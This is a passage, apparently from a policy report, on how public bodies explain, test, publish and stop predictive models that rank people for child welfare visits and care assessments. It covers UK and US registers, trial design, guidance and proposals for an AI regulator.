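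In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order against cutting budgets without adequate notice. The following year the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, examined the formula. The department had discarded a large share of its records before fitting the formula, and he found the results too unreliable to be a fair basis for cutting anyone's care. He also found the appeals process inadequate, because many of the people affected needed help to appeal and had nobody to provide it.

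Notice alone would not have been enough in this case. A clear letter would have told people how an unreliable formula had set their budgets, but the amounts would still have been wrong. The claimants also had an advantage over Mr Evans because they already received care, which US courts treat as a kind of property. Someone still waiting for an assessment would find it harder to show that the state had taken anything away.

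### Two explanations that people could use

A good explanation would separate the council's reason for acting from the reason for the case's place in the ranking, because a person may want to challenge either. The council might give the boy's mother this letter when the social worker arrives, since an earlier warning could sometimes endanger a child. The details are invented.

> We are visiting because your son's nursery told us on 3 March that he often arrives hungry, and a supervisor who read the report decided that a social worker should see him. We also use a computer model to help us decide whom to visit first. It compares your records with those of other families and estimates the chance of a child entering care within two years. For your son the estimate was 21%, which is not a finding about how you look after him. The estimate put your family 84th of 1,000 referrals, and we had staff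 for 100 visits. An investigation recorded at your address in 2021, which confirmed neglect, and two referrals in the past year raised the estimate most. Without the investigation, the estimate would have been 11% and your family would have been about 230th. Another 68 items had smaller effects, and you can ask for the list. If any of this is wrong, you can tell the social worker or telephone the number below. A supervisor who was not involved will check it within two working days, correct the record and decide again whether we need to see your son.

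The mother can now say that the investigation concerned her sister. The letter does not name the person investigated, which protects the sister's privacy, but the address and date are enough for the mother to recognise the mistake. Correcting it would keep the false record out of later decisions, including the next score, though the supervisor might still want someone to see the boy because of the nursery's report.

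Mr Evans needs his letter as soon as the council puts him on the list.

> You asked us for a care assessment on 2 March. About 600 people are waiting, and we assess about 30 a week. A computer model has placed you 540th, so we expect to see you in about 18 weeks, or later if people with more urgent needs join the list. No member of staff has checked your place. You are low on the list mainly because our records show that your wife can lift you and that you have not had a fall this year. If your wife could not lift you, you would be about 120th, and we would expect to see you in about four weeks. If our records are wrong or things have changed, telephone the number below. You can also ask for a social worker to review your place, even if the records are right. We will reply within three working days. If you cannot manage safely, tell us now, because we can arrange urgent help before an assessment.

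Both letters name the facts that would change the result if they were wrong, and a fuller list covers the rest. For Mr Evans, that fact is the record of what his wife can do, although his age might have a larger weight.

The three-day reply matters as much as the explanation. Under the draft guidance, the council must act on a challenge without undue delay and within a month, with up to two more months for a complex request. This council would assess about 130 other people in a month, so if it took that long to correct Mr Evans's record, the correction alone would take as long as his whole wait should have been.

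## Publication, testing and the power to stop a system

Mr Evans can challenge his place on the waiting list because the imagined council wrote to tell him about it. But the letter does not help him judge whether the model puts the right people first. If the model ranks people wrongly, correcting his record does not make anyone else's place more reliable. The council therefore also has a duty to tell the public that the system exists, show that it works, and name someone who can stop it.

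A public body can publish details of a system, test it, or keep the power to stop it, and still neglect the other two. The Food Standards Agency described its inspection tool in the national register but gave no accuracy figure. New York's child welfare agency tested its severe-harm model on past cases but does not tell families when the model flags them. Bristol's council shut down its two exploitation models, but by then nobody could find the code needed to test them.

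### The national register of algorithms

The UK government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template for each tool, and a public website holds the completed records. A record describes what the tool is for, how it works, what data it uses and what part it plays in decisions. It also lists a senior responsible owner and any outside supplier.

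The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, including tools that only triage or score cases. One of its examples is a model that scores people to help set their priority for a public service, which matches Mr Evans's waiting list. Records are due once a tool reaches the pilot stage, and the responsible team should mark the record "Retired" when the tool goes out of use.

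However, the requirement applies only to central government and to national bodies that deal with the public. The government encourages councils to publish records but does not require them to. In February 2024 ministers said they intended to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out plans to reach more public bodies within a year, but gave only the remaining national bodies as an example.

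Few councils seem to have volunteered. Computer Weekly reported that Sutton, a London borough that uses technology to help people live independently for longer, was one of ten public sector organisations that had opted in, so by that count at most ten councils had done so. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a total of 125 published records in 2026 but doesn't separate councils from departments. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified that March. They needed a firm central instruction to do this, but not a legal duty. Councils have had no such instruction.

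Even a compulsory register would leave out some tools that affect triage. Government policy does not require a record when a civil servant occasionally uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting, but it does when a department uses a model to summarise public submissions for staff who will then make decisions. Most English children's services that use AI have Copilot. If a supervisor starts using it to summarise referrals, it moves into the category that needs a record, possibly without anyone in the council noticing.

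Public bodies can withhold details for the same reasons they can refuse a freedom-of-information request, such as commercial confidentiality. The government warns them to use that exemption sparingly and expects suppliers to accept publication as a condition of the work. It advises public bodies to state this when they invite bids, which is much easier than persuading a supplier afterwards.

According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials evaluated in March 2026 how far the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. Increasing understanding is a sensible aim, but increasing trust is a doubtful one because an accurate record of a model that misses four out of five children should make people trust the model less.

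### New York City's yearly list

New York City has gone further by making disclosure compulsory. A 2022 city law requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public, including each tool's purpose, data and any supplier. The law covers the city's child welfare agency, so residents can find out that the agency scores investigations for the risk of severe harm, though they still cannot find out whether it scored an investigation into them.

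In February 2023 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city governed its use of AI. His auditors looked at four agencies, including the child welfare agency, and found that the city required agencies to report their tools but had no effective rules on how to use them, so each agency had developed its own approach. An agency can list a model every year without anyone having to check that it is accurate or fair.

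An English council with fewer tools to list is not necessarily doing better. Without a list, its councillors and residents may not know what to ask about. But the New York audit suggests that even with a list, someone has to ask for the test results.

### Four stages of testing

A council can test a ranking in stages, each of which can reveal faults the previous one could not. It should decide in advance what result would make it stop.

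| Stage | What the council does | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Scores old referrals the model has not seen and compares its choices with those of staff | The model finds no more children in danger than staff or a short checklist |
| Silent trial | Scores new referrals as they arrive, but hides the scores from staff | Scores arrive too late, or are much less accurate than on past cases |
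| Controlled trial | Shows staff the scores for a random share of referrals | Children fare no better when staff can see the scores |
| Monitoring | Checks errors regularly, overall and by group | Errors exceed a limit set in advance |

The main official advice in England, the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), follows a similar order. It recommends first testing a tool on historic data, including its precision and recall and its accuracy for different groups. It warns that these results can mislead, partly because a model trained on old records does not reflect recent policy changes. It then recommends a pilot on live data that does not yet affect the public, for example by running the tool alongside existing processes.

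A silent trial also tests the flow of data. It would show how often a score comes too late to use, as happened in Colorado and Mie. A test on old records would not show this, because all the data is already there.

During a silent trial, a supervisor might screen out a report about a boy whom the hidden model ranks third out of 1,000. If he is later hurt, his family will ask why the council ignored its own warning. Nobody yet knows whether the scores are accurate, and acting on every high score would turn the trial into live use of an untested system. But the records behind a score might show a plain danger, for example that someone who has just moved in has a conviction for violence against a child. The council could have a senior social worker from outside the screening team read the records of the very highest-scoring children whom staff screened out. She would pass on facts like these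 but not the scores, and the analysts would count her interventions separately.

A controlled trial is fairly easy to defend, because families whose scores stay hidden get the same service as before and the council's legal duties to them do not change. The Department for Education accepts that good trials can give significant confidence in a tool. It advises councils to have an independent expert run them and to be open about them, so that people do not think the council is experimenting on children.

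The harder problem is size. A common rule of thumb for the number of children needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of children who come to harm, averaged over the two groups, and d is the difference the council hopes to detect. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose 10% of referred children go to hospital with an injury within a year, and the council hopes that showing staff the scores will cut this to 8%. The average is 9% and the difference is 2 percentage points, so a trial needs about 3,300 children in each group (16 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02²). A council with referrals for 4,000 children a year could enrol both groups in about 20 months. To detect a cut in severe harm from 1% to 0.8%, it would need about 36,000 children in each group and almost 18 years to enrol them.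 Both trials would need somewhat more children than this, because siblings tend to have similar outcomes.

One council therefore cannot test whether a model prevents the rarest and worst harm. It can measure a more common outcome instead, as the Colorado researchers did with hospital visits, or join other councils in a shared trial. Twenty councils of this size could enrol enough children in about 11 months to study severe harm, if they all used the same model, and showed it to staff and counted harm in the same way.

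The council has to keep checking the model after the trial. The Department for Education suggests reviewing a tool at set intervals, perhaps monthly at first, and testing its accuracy for different groups each time. Accuracy is hard to test for small groups. Suppose 40% of flags normally lead to a visit that confirms a serious concern, and the model flags 24 children from one minority group in a quarter. About ten of those flags should be confirmed. If only seven are, the council has learned very little, because chance often produces such a result. Four or fewer would happen by chance only about once in 75 quarters, so that would be a reasonable point to pause the model for that group and investigate.

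A major change should send the system back to an earlier stage. The Department for Education advises councils to repeat their ethical and data protection checks when they add datasets or cover a larger area. Losing a dataset can be just as damaging. Bristol's exploitation models, for example, were in effect new models once they ran on police data alone, and needed new tests.

### What the guidance leaves optional

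The guidance is non-statutory, so a council doesn't break any rule simply by ignoring it, although it may still break data protection or equality law. The government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wrote the guidance at the department's request, after What Works for Children's Social Care and others had recommended a national standard. The unit consulted councils, social workers, suppliers and data rights groups for a year.

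The department is more cautious about prediction than many suppliers are. It notes that recent evaluations have not shown machine learning to be effective at identifying risks to individual children. It advises councils to master simpler analysis before attempting predictions, and not to build a tool that refers high-scoring children for assessment without a professional considering the evidence. It also recommends an independent evaluator for tools that make predictions or identify individual families.

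The department leaves several important decisions to councils. It tells them to set thresholds for precision and recall but suggests no minimum, so a council could choose a figure that its model already meets. What Works for Children's Social Care reduced this risk by fixing its 65% standard in advance. The department describes a controlled trial as valuable but does not require one before a tool goes live. It first says that developers "are encouraged" to publish information about a tool and later that they "should" do so, but neither wording creates a duty.

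The guidance is weakest on stopping the use of a tool. It recommends winding down a tool that is no longer relevant or is not meeting its aims, possibly in phases, but it does not require the council to specify who decides this or what evidence should lead to that decision. It also covers only children's social care, so it does not apply to Mr Evans's waiting list or to restaurant inspections.

Without firm requirements, a council can start using a system before it has worked out how to evaluate it. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that Barking and Dagenham was still developing ways to evaluate OneView after staff had started using it. By then the council could no longer collect a clean record of how decisions were made without the system. The institute recommends that councils complete algorithmic transparency reports and define success before they buy a system.

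### Who can switch it off

Several people and organisations share responsibility for a council's ranking, and most of them cannot stop it.

A supplier usually knows the model best, but its duties to the council are mostly those in the contract. The Department for Education warns that there has been little evaluation of commercial tools, that councils without technical staff find suppliers hard to scrutinise, and that commercial confidentiality may prevent suppliers from explaining how a model was developed. The council remains responsible for handling data lawfully, and it cannot pass on its equality duty either. It therefore needs to secure certain rights before it signs:

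- access to the list of features, the weights and enough data to repeat the tests
- notice of any change to the model, with time to test it
- permission to publish accuracy figures, including bad ones
- the right to suspend the model at once without paying a penalty
- a copy of the code and documentation that the council can keep

Bristol's missing code shows why the last of these terms matters, and Hackney's withheld evaluations show why the third does. A supplier may charge more for such terms, but a council without the money for them probably also lacks the money to supervise the model.

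The director of children's services, a post that English law requires, is the natural person in the council to hold the power to stop a children's model. She is already accountable for the service and can order staff to go back to the previous method. For that to be possible, the council has to maintain the previous method, and it may be unable to if it has cut the supervisors who used to read the referrals. The council should also let a named deputy suspend the model at night or during holidays, because a data fault like Allegheny's can affect scores at any time.

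Elected members can ask questions that managers have not asked. In most English councils, a scrutiny committee of councillors can call officers to give evidence, examine a decision and ask the council's leaders to reconsider it, but cannot overrule them. The committee needs the right figures to do this well, and a "success rate" alone, like Somerset's, does not provide them.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigates in response to complaints. It can find a council at fault and recommend a remedy or a change of practice, but it cannot order the council to switch off a model. People are unlikely to complain about a ranking they do not know about, so the Ombudsman depends on the council having met its duty to publish.

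Individual social workers in England must register with Social Work England, which can restrict or end their right to practise. This gives a social worker good reason to think for herself, but it can also distort how she uses a score. If she overrides a high score and the child is hurt, the record will show that she ignored a warning. She is much less likely to face an inquiry for following a mistaken score and visiting a family needlessly. Over time, that difference could push staff to follow high scores whatever they think of them. Managers can reduce the pressure by judging staff on the reasons they recorded at the time. They should also not hold a social worker responsible for faults in a model she could not examine.

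A sunset clause ends permission to use a system on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so stopping the system does not depend on anyone's courage. The Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026) proposes sunset clauses, along with assessments before deployment, authorisation for each use and periodic audits. If a council approved a model for two years, the director would have to present fresh evidence to keep it. Without such a clause, critics have to find the evidence to end its use, often without access to the data.

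### Proposals for a national regulator

In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, reviewed the use of AI across the public sector in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*. It concluded that government was not open enough about its use of AI, and that it was too hard to find out where AI was being used. It wanted existing regulators to adapt and saw no need for a new AI regulator. It also wanted public bodies to assess and monitor their systems and make clear who was responsible for them.

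On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, took a different view on the regulator and called for an AI Bill and a single independent oversight body. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, regulators cannot currently test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks, and the law places most of the responsibility on users instead of designers.

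Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that, under the proposals, high-risk systems could need approval before release or use. It adds that the committee does not accept a "human in the loop" as a safeguard if that person lacks the information or independence to question the result. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* explains that everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out checks, graded by their role and the seriousness of the risk. A supplier could then no longer leave all the checking to customers such as councils. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) reports that the new body could also withdraw risky systems. This would give someone outside the council the power to stop a ranking.

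There are good arguments on the other side. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office, which told the committee that the challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam and her colleagues doubt that one regulator could know enough about every sector. In Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, regulators warn that new powers will achieve little without more money. At least 13 UK regulators already have duties relating to AI.

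For triage, approval before use would catch only some faults. A regulator could reject a model with a badly chosen target or no comparison with staff, but it could not know in advance how supervisors in a particular office would use the scores, which made a large difference between the two Colorado counties. Approval would therefore need conditions, such as a controlled trial and a deadline for the council to report its results. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November 2026.

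### Why public bodies have cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University studied 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Some agencies had come to doubt that their systems worked. Others faced critical press coverage, protests from civil society groups or legal action, and often more than one of these.

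A study of cancelled systems cannot show which pressures work best, because it leaves out systems that survived the same criticism. The Associated Press investigated Allegheny's tool, and the county kept it, while Oregon dropped a similar tool within weeks. This may be because Allegheny could point to evaluations, whereas no published measurement showed what Oregon's tool had done.

The timing of a cancellation matters too. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a short pilot, whereas Rotterdam and Illinois stopped their systems only after outside criticism or children's deaths. Planned tests can expose a bad system before it has ranked many people. Journalists and courts usually get involved much later, and only if they learn that the system exists.

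### Six million dollars for prediction in the United States

The US government is paying for new models on a larger scale. In 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, a federal agency, awarded $6 million to ten child welfare authorities, about $600,000 each, for three-year projects. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the recipients as eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation, a tribal government. Some will use models to triage hotline calls, and others to match children with foster homes or cut paperwork.

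The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires grant recipients to monitor their models over time and explain how they will adjust the weights, check the risk thresholds and allow staff to override scores. Recipients must also involve families in design and oversight, report twice a year and share what they learn. Federal officials review and approve the plans before work begins. English councils have no comparable outside check when they develop a model with their own money.

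The conditions are much weaker on proving that the models help. Applications could earn up to 120 points, including 40 for organisational capacity and only 10 for evaluation. Applicants could earn another 10 for joining, or promising to join, A Home for Every Child, a federal campaign to have one foster home available for each child who needs one. The evaluation criteria cover how an agency will track its activities and outcomes, but do not require a controlled trial, an outside evaluator or a comparison with staff working without the models' scores.

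The agency's rules on equality could also discourage states from counting false alarms by race, which is a necessary check. As far as the law allows, the agency bars recipients from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, yet in the same notice it asks applicants for experience in reducing bias and dealing with equity. A state would therefore have to ask whether the grant could pay for the count.

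Federal officials plan to track the projects alongside data from A Home for Every Child. That campaign's main measure is the ratio of foster homes to children in care. The ratio improves whenever agencies remove fewer children, whether those left at home are safe or agencies have missed that they are in danger. To distinguish between these cases, officials would need hospital records or another measure of harm.

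Alex Adams, who heads the agency, says all the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". He also points out that any state can already claim federal money for half of certain predictive modelling costs, without waiting for another round of grants. The projects were due to start on 30 September 2026 and run for three years, so other states could install similar tools before the results are known.

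The money would probably be enough to pay for better evidence. Introducing the Colorado tool and running it for two years cost less than half of one grant, although a statewide system would cost more. The states that use models to triage hotline calls could agree on shared measures of harm, show scores for a random share of referrals and combine their results. Together they might enrol enough children to study outcomes too rare for any single county to measure.
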